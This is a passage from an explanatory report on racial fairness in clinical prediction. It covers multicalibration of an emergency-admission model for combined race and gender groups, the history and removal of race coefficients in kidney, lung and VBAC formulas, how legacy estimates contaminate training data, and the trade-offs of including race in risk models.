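The model looks perfectly calibrated for Black patients, White patients, women and men, but its prediction is off by 10 percentage points in each of the four combined groups. An ordinary regression can easily make this mistake even when race and gender are inputs, because it adds one weight for race and another for gender. It cannot represent a gender difference that runs in opposite directions in two racial groups unless the developer adds a term for the combination.

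The idea of looking at combinations comes from intersectionality, which began in Black feminist thought and which the 2022 framework also draws on. Elle Lett and the computer scientist William La Cava applied it to health prediction in a 2023 commentary and warned against reducing it to a longer table of groups. Cava Lab's *Translating Intersectionality to Fair Machine Learning* (2023) summarises their argument that the theory applies to how people collect data, whether they can interpret a model, whether it works at another site, and what happens to patients after a hospital starts to use it. The theory also gives hospitals a reason not to use machine learning for a given purpose if the data cannot represent a marginalised group adequately.

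The 2025 study takes up the narrower question of what a developer gains by correcting a model for combined groups instead of for race and gender separately. For calibration, it uses a condition called multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let Y be 1 if the patient is admitted and 0 if not, and let R be the model's predicted probability. C is the list of groups that the developer cares about, and I is a band of predictions, such as 40% to 50%. The condition is:

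|E[Y − R | patient in G, R in I]| ≤ α, for every group G in C and every band I

For members of any listed group who receive similar predictions, the average prediction must be within α of the share who are admitted. Ordinary calibration is the special case where the only listed group is everybody. In the example above, the predictions meet the condition with an α of zero when the listed groups are Black patients, White patients, women and men, but fail it for any α below 0.1 when the groups are the four combinations of race and sex.

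The algorithm, multicalibration boosting, corrects a trained model. It compares the average prediction with the admission rate in every group and band. Where the gap exceeds α, it shifts those patients' predictions to close the gap. With the four combined groups, it would lower Black women's score from 50% to 40% and raise Black men's to 60%. A shift can move patients into a different band, and when groups overlap, a correction for women can disturb the calibration for Black patients. The algorithm therefore repeats the pass until no gap is larger than α. A second setting, γ, excludes groups below a certain share of the data, since a gap in a tiny group may be due to chance.

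Closing calibration gaps does not equalise false-negative rates, so these need another method. The study used an optimiser that trains many versions of a model, each weighting patients differently. It keeps the versions whose subgroup false-negative rates could not be lowered further without losing accuracy, then picks a compromise among them.

### What the 2025 study found

Lett and colleagues tested this on two datasets. The larger contains 160,016 adult visits from MIMIC-IV, a public research database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the other contains the 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. The models predict admission 10 to 20 minutes after triage, so staff can start looking for a bed hours before the doctor decides. A patient whose admission the model fails to predict usually still gets a bed, but later.

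The researchers trained two kinds of model, a regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees), on a random half of the visits and tested them on the other half. They repeated this 100 times with different splits. In each round they compared a model with no correction, models corrected for a single attribute or for race and gender separately, and a model corrected for the combined groups. They measured every model's errors in the combined groups.

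| Average in MIMIC-IV's combined groups | No correction | Race and gender separately | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| False-negative rate | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.125 |

Correcting for combined groups thus removed about twice as much calibration error as correcting for race and gender separately. The absolute differences are modest. For every 1,000 patients who go to a ward, the combined correction identifies 17 more than the uncorrected model and 7 more than the separate correction.

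Overall accuracy fell only slightly. In MIMIC-IV, the probability that the model ranks an admitted patient above a discharged one stayed at 0.85 for most versions and fell to 0.84 for the one with combined false-negative correction. At Boston Children's it fell from 0.88 to 0.87. Because this measure depends only on how the model ranks patients, it would not change if a hospital found more admissions simply by flagging more people. The optimiser penalises wrong flags, but the study's plots show that lower subgroup false-negative rates come with somewhat lower balanced accuracy, which averages the model's success on admitted and discharged patients.

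The 100 repetitions show that the result does not depend on a lucky split of the data. But each split reshuffles the same visits to the same hospital, so the very small p-values from comparing 100 runs do not show that the correction would help as much with next year's patients or in another city.

MIMIC-IV's admission rates suggest why combining attributes helped there.

| Visits that ended in admission, MIMIC-IV | Women | Men | All |
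|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 27% | 48% | 36% |
| Asian | 29% | 43% | 35% |
| Black | 11% | 18% | 14% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| White | 36% | 42% | 39% |

Men's visits ended in admission more often than women's in every group, but the ratio of men's to women's rates varied. Hispanic men's rate was nearly double Hispanic women's, while White men's was only about 15% higher than White women's. A correction that treats gender the same way in every racial group cannot fit both. Among the children in Boston, boys and girls had almost identical rates within each of the large racial groups, so a split by gender could reveal less.

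### The groups that are too small to correct

American Indian and Alaska Native patients account for 427 of the MIMIC-IV visits, or 0.27%. The study's cut-off γ is 0.1% of the data, about 160 visits in the full dataset or 80 in the half used for training. Women made 257 of the group's visits, well above the full-dataset cut-off, and men made 170, only just above it.

But the algorithm makes its corrections within bands of predicted risk. If the cut-off applies to each band of each group, a band would qualify for correction only if it contained at least 94% of the men's visits or 62% of the women's. That is unlikely for men, because about half of their visits ended in admission and their predictions were probably spread out. The method may therefore do little for the group that the 2022 framework most prioritises keeping.

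The optimiser for false-negative rates had even less data. To save computing time, the researchers trained it on only 10% of the MIMIC-IV data, about 16,000 visits. A sample of that size would include roughly 7 admissions of American Indian or Alaska Native women and 8 of men in the same category, too few to distinguish a chance miss from a real fault in the model.

Small groups also inflate the measured error. Calibration error averages the sizes of the gaps between predicted and observed rates, so chance differences in either direction add to it. In a band of 13 patients whose true chance of admission is 30%, the observed rate will typically miss by about 10 percentage points, even if the model is perfect. Part of the study's initial error of 0.083 is probably this kind of noise, which no correction could remove. The same noise affects every method, so it distorts the comparison between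 them less.

Changing the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. When Lett and colleagues raised it to 10%, the algorithm skipped the small groups and the methods gave similar results. When they used a low cut-off with a very strict α, the corrections fitted chance patterns in the training data, and predictions on new visits were worse for some combined groups than before correction.

### Testing the study by the framework

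Elle Lett led both the 2022 framework and the 2025 study. By the framework's standards, the study has a concept of race, since intersectionality treats race as a position within systems of discrimination, but it covers context less well. The inputs for both hospitals include race, gender, age, vital signs and the complaint, but not insurance or anything about the patient's neighbourhood. The models can therefore become more accurate for Black women without showing why they were less accurate before.

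The study describes race and ethnicity as self-reported, but its data only partly support this. MIMIC-IV's field includes the value "unable to obtain", which a staff member enters about a patient. Clerks may well have asked everyone else and recorded their answers, but the list of values does not show whether they did, and staff at other hospitals have sometimes guessed. The two hospitals also recorded different things. Boston Children's asked separately whether a patient was Hispanic, while the MIMIC-IV analysis lists "Hispanic or Latino" alongside the races.

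The analysis also appears to leave out patients recorded as "Other". The researchers describe merging unknown answers into "Other", yet the five named groups in MIMIC-IV add up to the full total of 160,016, which leaves no room for an "Other" group. At Boston Children's, the total of 22,222 visits includes "Other", but the shares reported for the combined groups fit a total of 13,715, the number of visits without "Other". This suggests that 38% of the visits there, most of them by Hispanic children, are missing from the combined-group results. Excluding these patients is defensible because a correction for "Other" would be hard to interpret, but it means the study doesn't measure how well the method works for them.

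In MIMIC-IV, 13.7% of Black patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 38.8% of White patients' visits. The admission label records doctors' decisions, as it does at Halden Street, so the largest question is whether the gap comes from differences between the patients or from unequal treatment.

Some evidence of unequal treatment comes from pediatric care. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) found that Black children had lower odds of admission than White children with the same triage acuity (odds ratio 0.86). The disparities were largest among children with normal vital signs, for whom doctors presumably have more discretion, and among those with public insurance. Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* (2025) puts the number of visits at about 340,000 and advises hospitals to look first at decisions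 made earlier in the visit, which can affect the decision to admit.

A difference of that size would explain little of the gap in MIMIC-IV. Applying an odds ratio of 0.86 to the White rate of 38.8% gives about 35%, still far above 13.7%. The comparison is rough because it applies a figure for children to adults and takes triage levels as given, though nurses may have assigned those unequally too. Still, it suggests that most of the gap comes from who visits the emergency department and why, and that a smaller part comes from unequal treatment, which matters a good deal to the patients affected.

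Multicalibration cannot separate these explanations, and it can make unequal treatment worse. In the invented example, the algorithm lowered Black women's score from 50% to 40% because doctors admitted only 40 of the 100. If doctors wrongly sent home 10 others who needed a bed, the original 50% was right, and the correction made the model reproduce the doctors' mistake. The false-negative rate has the same problem because it counts only patients whom doctors admitted.

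### Where splitting should stop

Critics of this approach point out that groups can always be split further. Race and gender give ten groups in MIMIC-IV. Adding three types of insurance and four age bands makes 120, and ten bands of predicted risk make 1,200 cells. The 80,000 training visits would then average 67 per cell, below the study's cut-off of 80. Disability, language and immigration history would still be missing, though there is as much reason to include them as insurance. Any stopping point therefore looks arbitrary or depends on which data the hospital happened to record.

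Critics also object that intersectionality describes how institutions hold power over people, not cells in a table. A hospital may still dismiss a Black woman's pain even if the model's predictions are perfectly calibrated for Black women. They argue that correcting the model treats a criticism of institutions as a software problem, and lets a hospital report that it has dealt with the matter.

Lett and La Cava had largely conceded this two years before the study appeared. In their commentary, they treat intersectionality as a source of hard questions rather than a problem anyone can solve, and they ask what developers owe to groups too small for certainty. The 2025 study is therefore best read as a test of one modest part of their programme. A hospital that will use an admission model anyway will miss fewer patients if it corrects for combined groups, and intersectionality gives it no reason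 to prefer the less accurate version.

Halden Street can limit its splits to cases where it has a specific reason to expect a difference, such as evidence that nurses rate Black women's pain lower, and enough patients to detect one. For smaller groups, it can pool several years of data or use a statistical model that starts from the estimates for the patient's race and gender and adjusts them only as far as the data justify. Neither method will produce a reliable figure from seven admissions. The hospital's report should then show a wide margin of error, and the hospital has to decide whether bed managers should rely on the model's flags for those patients at all.

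## Race terms in clinical formulas

Doctors used race to adjust their estimates long before hospitals had machine learning. In the older clinical formulas, the adjustment is usually one visible number, so researchers can trace where it came from and what happened when institutions removed it. The formulas for kidney function, lung function and the chance of vaginal birth after a caesarean have changed since 2021, but hospitals still train new models on records that contain the old results.

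### The kidney equations

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres per 1.73 square metres of body surface. It is about 120 to 130 in healthy young adults, and a rate below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring it directly requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, which is impractical in routine care. Laboratories instead measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. Since muscular people also have more creatinine, laboratories use a formula to convert the reading into an estimated GFR.

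Levey, Coresh and colleagues (2006), in *Using Standardized Serum Creatinine Values*, gave the version that many US laboratories adopted, the MDRD equation, named after a trial of diet in kidney disease:

GFR = 175 × creatinine^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203) × 0.742 if female × 1.212 if Black

The researchers fitted this regression to direct measurements of GFR in the trial's 1,628 patients. They used logarithms, so race multiplies the estimate instead of adding to it. Black patients typically had a measured GFR about 21% higher than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. The race factor was 1.18 in a longer version of the equation that also used blood urea and albumin, another case of a race coefficient that depends on the other inputs.

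Only 197 of the patients in the MDRD study were African American. Levey and colleagues wrote that study staff assigned ethnicity "without explicit criteria, probably by examination of skin color". In Roth's terms, the 1.212 multiplier in the MDRD kidney function equation is therefore a factor for observed race, the race that other people perceive a person to be.

In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI published a replacement based on 8,254 people from ten studies, 2,601 of them Black. Most of these studies had asked participants for their race. The new factor was 1.159:

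GFR = 141 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 if female × 1.159 if Black

Here κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women. The "min" and "max" terms make the estimate fall slowly as creatinine rises within the normal range and steeply above it.

In clinics, the software took race from the registration field, or the laboratory printed two estimates and left the doctor to pick one. A factor that researchers had derived using one measure of race could therefore be applied using another. Both equations classified every patient as Black or not Black and had no rule for a patient with one Black parent.

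Take a 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre.

| Equation | Estimate if recorded as not Black | Estimate if recorded as Black |
|---|---|---|
| MDRD | 18.0 | 21.8 |
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| CKD-EPI 2009, factor dropped | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant when GFR falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, the same man could qualify if his record listed him as White but not if it listed him as Black. A Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to 17.3 before the adjusted one reached 20, which took an extra 16 months for someone losing 2 points a year.

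*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates of kidney function with and without the race coefficient in 1,658 self-identified Black adults with kidney disease. Patients reached the threshold sooner without the coefficient. But the study also found that the common estimates corresponded poorly with directly measured kidney function, so an earlier date was not necessarily right for a given patient.

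### The muscle-mass explanation

The usual explanation for the factor was that Black people have more muscle on average, and so make more creatinine. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends this explanation, which many critics have called debunked. The paper cites a large national health survey in which Black participants had on average 11% more muscle mass than White participants, and other studies in which a difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, height and weight. It also notes that the factor is often misread as a claim that Black people have better kidneys, when it meant only that they have higher creatinine at the same level of kidney function.

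The survey supports an average difference in muscle, but it is weaker evidence that this difference explains the factor. An 11% difference is fairly near the 16% adjustment from 2009 but only about half of the 21% adjustment in MDRD. A national study of 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease tested the explanation more directly by recording body composition and the amount of creatinine in urine. Adding these measurements did not remove the error that appeared when the researchers left race out of the formula. Muscle may therefore explain some of the difference, but nobody has fully explained the rest.

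The data did show a difference in creatinine, whatever its cause, so an equation that ignores it will be wrong on average for some group. But an average over 197 or 2,601 Black Americans is a poor guide to the muscle mass of a particular patient, such as the woman from Addis Ababa at Halden Street. If muscle is the reason for the adjustment, adjusting for muscle mass directly would make more sense.

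Many race terms in clinical formulas began as a progressive effort to serve Black patients better, according to David Jones, who teaches the culture of medicine at Harvard. He told The Markup (*Is the patient Black?*, 2025) that the mistake was not checking carefully enough how the tools worked in practice.

### Refitting the equation without race

Some hospitals responded to criticism by deleting the 1.159, which gives every Black patient the estimate for a non-Black patient. For its 2021 equation, the CKD-EPI group instead reran the regression on the data behind the 2009 equation with no race term, so the other numbers changed too. The 141 became 142, the exponent −1.209 became −1.200, and the terms for age and sex shifted slightly. The estimate for the 59-year-old man rises from 18.0 to 19.3 if he is White and falls from 20.9 to 19.3 if he is Black.

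The researchers then tested the equations on 4,050 other people with directly measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error in each group. The last column was calculated from unrounded figures.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, factor dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
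| 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Refitting divided the error between the groups, whereas deleting the factor had put nearly all of it on Black patients. The difference between the groups did not shrink. How the error divides depends on the share of Black participants in the data used for fitting, which was 31.5%. When the researchers varied that share from 0% to 100%, the error in each group changed, but the difference between the groups stayed the same. So a doctor can use the 2021 equation without knowing a patient's race, although the racial make-up of the original studies still affects the result.

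Newspapers usually say that the old formula made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were (e.g. The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The first row of the table only weakly supports this. After the researchers adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the 2009 equation was accurate for Black participants and too low for everyone else. The difference of about 3 points between the groups remained. For a transplant queue, this difference matters more than either group's error alone because patients compete for places.

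For an individual, all these errors are small compared with the ordinary imprecision of the test. With each creatinine equation, 85% to 90% of estimates fell within 30% of the measured value. A patient whose true GFR is 20 can easily get an estimate of 15 or 25, so none of the equations is precise enough for a cut-off at exactly 20.

Cystatin C, the second substance in the last row, is a protein whose blood level depends much less on muscle. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* describes estimates based on it as independent of race and ancestry, but the test costs more and many laboratories do not offer it. A task force of the two main US kidney organisations therefore recommended that all laboratories adopt the 2021 creatinine equation immediately. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force deliberated for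 ten months and judged each option on its accuracy, practicality and consequences for care.

The European laboratory federation instead keeps the 2009 equation and does not report separate values for Black people, partly because fewer Black people live in Europe, as *CYSTATIN C* explains. This keeps the more accurate equation for White patients but gives Black patients the version that was 7.1 points too low in the US test, though that error may not carry over to Black Europeans.

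### Diagnoses, drugs and transplants after the change

The CKD-EPI group projected that the 2021 equation would raise the number of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 4.56 million to 5.18 million, and lower the number of other adults from 25.17 million to 22.02 million. Deleting the race factor from the earlier equation would have had a larger effect on Black patients. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that 981,038 more Black adults would have had a GFR below 60, raising the share below that line from 5.8% to 10.4%.

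A diagnosis can lead to earlier treatment, but it can also rule out some treatments. US labelling rules out the diabetes drug metformin below a GFR of 30, so a Black patient whose estimate drops from 31 to 29 may have to stop taking it. If the new estimate is too low, that patient loses a useful drug unnecessarily. For White patients, the risk is that the new estimate is too high, which can delay a diagnosis or lead to a dose their kidneys can't clear. Defenders of the race term fairly point out that the change's benefits for people near the transplant threshold do not cancel these harms to people with milder disease.

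Any harm from using the 2021 race-free equation to dose drugs is hard to estimate, because many pharmacists use an older formula, Cockcroft-Gault, which is based on age, weight, sex and creatinine and never had a race term. The 2021 equation has not yet changed the doses they calculate. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for a move to race-free estimated GFR for decisions about medicines.

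The clearest gains have been in transplantation. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US waiting list, barred race-inclusive formulas on 27 July 2022, but the ban did not help people who had already joined the list late. From 5 January 2023, hospitals also had to find Black candidates who would have qualified sooner without the race term and credit them with the waiting time they had lost. Both dates are from Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*.

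More than 21,000 transplant candidates received waiting-time credit under a national policy to remedy the harms of race-based kidney function estimation, with a median gain of 1.7 years. According to HealthDay (2026), Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the same years could have contributed. However, the mechanism is unusually direct because waiting time helps determine candidates' ranking.

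Other figures need more caution. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) attributes the kidney transplants that 63 Philadelphia-area patients received in 2023 to restored waiting time, but some of those patients would probably have received a kidney that year anyway. OPTN (2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell over two years among Black candidates and every other group, so the policy is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline.

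Patients also needed old laboratory results to receive credit for waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up 274 Black patients who were eligible for a correction at one transplant centre. Only 109 received one, and for 104 others, staff could not find the results. Those who received a correction gained between one month and 21 years of waiting time.

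None of this helps patients who have not been referred to a specialist. A Stanford study of more than 547,000 adult patients found that the new equation did not change how often doctors referred Black patients to kidney specialists. Marika Cusick, the study's lead author, explains in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that doctors do not base these decisions on the estimate alone. A transplant centre has to apply a threshold of 20, but a family doctor who sees an estimate of 52 instead of 56 may reasonably make the same decision.

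### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and how fast. Doctors compare the result with a reference value for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. For most of the past few decades, they also adjusted the reference value for race, which lowered it by 10% to 15% for Black patients and 4% to 6% for Asian patients.

The practice has an ugly history. In the 1850s Samuel Cartwright, a doctor who defended slavery, measured enslaved people's lungs and attributed their lower readings to nature rather than to how they lived and worked. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* traces the invention of the spirometer to a wish to prove Black inferiority. That is doubtful, since John Hutchinson, who introduced it in London in the 1840s, was mainly interested in detecting lung disease and assessing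 people for life insurance. But researchers continued to compare lung function by race, and a review of 226 articles on the subject from 1922 to 2008 found that fewer than one in five defined race.

The modern reference values come from the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI). Its 2012 equations used measurements from 74,187 healthy non-smokers, grouped as White, Black, North East Asian and South East Asian, with an average for "Other". The "Black" equation used data from 3,545 African Americans, but laboratories applied it to Black patients from anywhere. At the public hospital studied in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, patients reported their race or the technician inferred it.

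Since 2023 the American Thoracic Society has recommended a single equation, GLI Global. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that this equation is a weighted average of the race-specific ones, and that it is "race neutral" only in the sense that users don't need to know a patient's race. In an invented example, the expected volume is 4.0 litres under the White equation, 3.4 under the Black one and 3.7 under the average, and a result below 80% of the expected value counts as abnormal.

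| Patient | Volume | Race-specific result | Race-neutral result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 2.9 litres | 85%, normal | 78%, abnormal |
| White man | 3.1 litres | 78%, abnormal | 84%, normal |

Real patients were reclassified in the same directions. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports that switching to race-neutral equations moved 22.8% of Black patients into a more severe category and 19.3% of White patients into a less severe one, with almost no patients in either group moving the opposite way.

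In *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Tests*, Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated the new equation's effects across the United States. It would change whether, or how severely, 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing, and whether 2.28 million are eligible for certain jobs. One type of impairment would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans.

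A lower result can help or harm patients, depending on what they need. It can support a disability claim or a place on the lung transplant list. It can also disqualify someone from a job as a firefighter, or lead a surgeon to conclude that a patient with lung cancer could not cope with losing part of a lung. A surgeon who keeps the old cut-offs after the switch will turn away more Black patients, even though their lungs have not changed.

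Diao and colleagues found that the two sets of equations predict illness and death about equally well. This weakens both the claim that doctors need race to interpret the test and the claim that dropping race makes the test more accurate. Ancestry, polluted air and poor nutrition in childhood all seem to contribute to differences in lung size. The better argument for dropping race is that if Black people's lungs are smaller partly because of pollution and poor nutrition, a separate standard for them treats the damage as normal.

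### Vaginal birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another or try to give birth vaginally. If labour succeeds, she recovers faster and avoids surgery. If it fails, she has an emergency operation, which is riskier than a planned one. In 2007 US researchers published a calculator for the chance of success. It first computes a score:

w = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × body mass index − 0.671 if African American − 0.680 if Hispanic + 0.888 if any earlier vaginal birth + 1.003 if a vaginal birth since the caesarean − 0.632 if the reason for the caesarean could recur

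The probability of success is e^w ÷ (1 + e^w). For a 30-year-old woman with a body mass index of 28 and none of the other factors, w is 0.916 and the chance of success is 71%. For an African American woman with the same values, w is 0.245 and the chance is 56%. A hospital that advised against labour when the chance of success was below 60% would advise only the second woman against it.

Research nurses had taken the data from hospital charts, so the terms reflect whatever race or ethnicity each hospital had recorded. When using the calculator, a doctor or midwife ticked the boxes during a consultation. The original study had also found that marital status and type of insurance correlated with success, but the researchers left these out of the calculator, and no one attributed the correlation with marital status to anatomy. Keeping race while dropping the social variables made it easier for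 users to interpret the race terms as biological, when they could equally have reflected how long staff at different hospitals let a labour continue.

A version without race has been available since 2021. It adds treatment for high blood pressure as an input and ranks patients about as well as the old version. There is less data on how this change affected patients than on the effects of the new kidney equation.

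### How far the change has gone

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) described a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. But The Markup cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five devices, five laboratory tests and one therapy recommendation that still involved race or ethnicity. McGovern noted in *From Equation to Equity* (October 2026) that even the race-free kidney equation has been adopted unevenly.

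One reason for the delay is that no single body is in charge of these tools. CHCF, a Californian health foundation, points out that clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers share responsibility for them. Some of the remaining race terms can also lead to more care for Black patients. According to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a common heart disease calculator has a race term, now optional, that gives Black patients a higher risk than others with the same risk factors, which can lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Removing the term could reduce preventive treatment for Black patients, so the case for removal has to be made separately for each formula.

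### Old results in new training data

When a laboratory switches to a new equation, its software usually applies it only to new results. Earlier estimates, diagnoses and referrals stay in the electronic health record, often with no note of which equation produced them, and developers later use them as inputs and labels.

Suppose Halden Street's laboratory switched to the 2021 equation in January 2023. The admission model's training data run from 2021 to 2024, so they include records from before and after the switch. The model's inputs include earlier diagnoses, such as chronic kidney disease. In 2021, a White patient with an estimate of 55 would have received that diagnosis. A Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine would have had an adjusted estimate of 63.7 and would not have been diagnosed. If the diagnosis adds 10 percentage points to the predicted chance of admission,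 the model might give the White patient 35% and the Black patient 25%. With a threshold of 30%, the software would flag only the White patient.

If the model also has race as an input, it can partly compensate for the old race adjustment by learning that Black patients without a kidney diagnosis are somewhat sicker than White patients without one. Deleting the race field would remove this compensation but leave the adjustment in place.

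A race term can also affect a model through its training labels, which is harder to notice. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient's GFR is below 60 and was trained on estimates from the 2009 equation. The CKD-EPI group projects that 6.5% of Black adults fall below 60 under the 2009 equation and 8.6% under the 2021 equation, while the share of other adults drops from 6.9% to 5.3%. A model that reproduced the 2009 rates perfectly would pass a calibration check against the 2009 labels, but compared with the 2021 labels it would predict too little kidney disease in Black patients and too much in other patients.

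If the record holds creatinine, age and sex, developers can recalculate every kidney function estimate with the same equation. They should do this even if they have deleted the race field, because creatinine and the old estimate together can show which patients received the race factor. For a 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, a stored estimate of 20.9 means he was recorded as Black. Developers can also recalculate lung results if the laboratory kept the volume in litres and the patient's height as well as the percentage. Those who pool records from several countries need to check which equation each laboratory used, because Europe and the United States now use different ones.

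Past decisions are much harder to correct than past GFR values. A developer can recalculate a GFR from 2019, but cannot know whether a doctor who saw the lower figure would have referred the patient, or what a specialist would then have found. The transplant centres had a strong reason to reconstruct the past and needed only the date on which a patient would have crossed one threshold. Even so, in the single-centre study, the records were missing for 38% of eligible patients.

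The old birth calculator may have left another kind of gap, in the data used to train new models. Researchers can observe whether labour succeeds only in women who attempt it. If the calculator discouraged some Black and Hispanic women who would have given birth vaginally, their records list a planned caesarean and contain nothing about how labour would have gone. A new model trained on the women who attempted labour would have fewer Black and Hispanic cases, and the women in those cases may differ from the women who were discouraged.

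## Giving a model race, withholding it or replacing it

When Halden Street trains a new risk model, it can include the race field, leave it out, or replace it with another variable, such as income or neighbourhood poverty. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on cancer, diabetes, heart disease and hospital admission. The best choice depends on what the model predicts and what doctors do with the prediction.

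### What a model loses without race

A model without the race field gives the same prediction to everyone who matches on its other inputs. If illness rates among these people differ by racial group, the prediction is an average of the groups' rates, usually closest to the rate of the largest group.

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) compared diabetes predictions made with and without race and ethnicity, using data on about 18,000 adults from a national health survey. The model without them used age and body mass index. About 2% of Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, while just under 1.5% of White people with a predicted risk of 2% did. US guidance suggests screening above a risk of about 1.5%, so relying on this model would mean not testing some Asian patients who would benefit and testing some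 White patients who didn't need it. Adding race and ethnicity made the predictions largely match the observed rates in every group.

The errors can be larger in cancer prediction. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed race from a model that helps doctors decide how often a woman needs a mammogram and whether she needs extra imaging. They used the records of 931,186 women. Among those screened every year, the version without race predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred in Black women and 28% more than occurred in Asian women. The original model had put 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer at intermediate or high risk, while the version without race put 47.5% of them in those groups.

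The original model's predictions matched the observed total in every group. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, probably because a regression with a term for each group reproduces each group's average in the data used to fit it. The probability that the model ranked a woman with advanced cancer above one without it was almost the same with race (0.682) as without (0.677), so a developer who looked only at that overall figure would have missed the problem.

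*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) reports that a version of a diabetes model without ethnicity also underpredicted the risk of Asian and Black patients. The data covered 477,558 patients, 94.3% of them White. Overall, using a prediction model still benefited every ethnic group.

Adding race doesn't always improve a model. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* describes a model that predicts cancerous and precancerous growths in the bowel. A procedure for selecting useful inputs did not select race. Its odds ratio was 1.08, but the confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.54 means the study could not rule out a moderate difference.

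The economist Charles Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, concludes that leaving race out would harm patients of all races. He reasons that a doctor who knows a patient's race can always ignore it, so knowing it can't make decisions worse on average. It improves them whenever the risk is above the treatment threshold for one group and below it for another. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that doctors should use race, like any other input, if it changes the probability of illness. This argument assumes that the predictions are right and that using race does no harm in itself, and critics dispute both assumptions.

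### Correcting for unreliable inputs

Race can also help when another input is less reliable for one group. Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, 200 of every 1,000 people have a close relative who had a certain cancer. 20% of these people will develop it too, compared with 5% of everyone else. The hospital has recorded this family history for everyone who has it in group B, but for only half of those in group A.

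| | No affected relative on record | Of these, will develop cancer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 correctly + 100 wrongly = 900 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 6.7% |
| Group B | 800 correctly | 40 | 5.0% |

If the groups are the same size, a model without race would give all these people a risk of 5.9%, which is too low for group A and too high for group B, even though the two groups have the same overall risk. A model that includes race can learn that a blank family history is weaker evidence of low risk in group A.

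*Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found that the availability and detail of family history in the records of 522,105 primary-care patients differed significantly by race, ethnicity and preferred language.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested the idea on colorectal cancer. They used a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, and counted who developed the cancer within ten years. Black participants were more likely than White participants not to know their family history (7.2% vs. 4.4%) and less likely to report an affected relative (5.9% vs. 8.4%), although they had a higher rate of the cancer themselves. A reported relative raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants but made no difference for Black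 participants.

The researchers then compared a model without race with one that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The model without race underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for White participants. Adding race raised the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more Black patients would be recommended for screening. It hardly improved how well the model ranked patients by risk (from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants, on the same measure as in the mammogram study).

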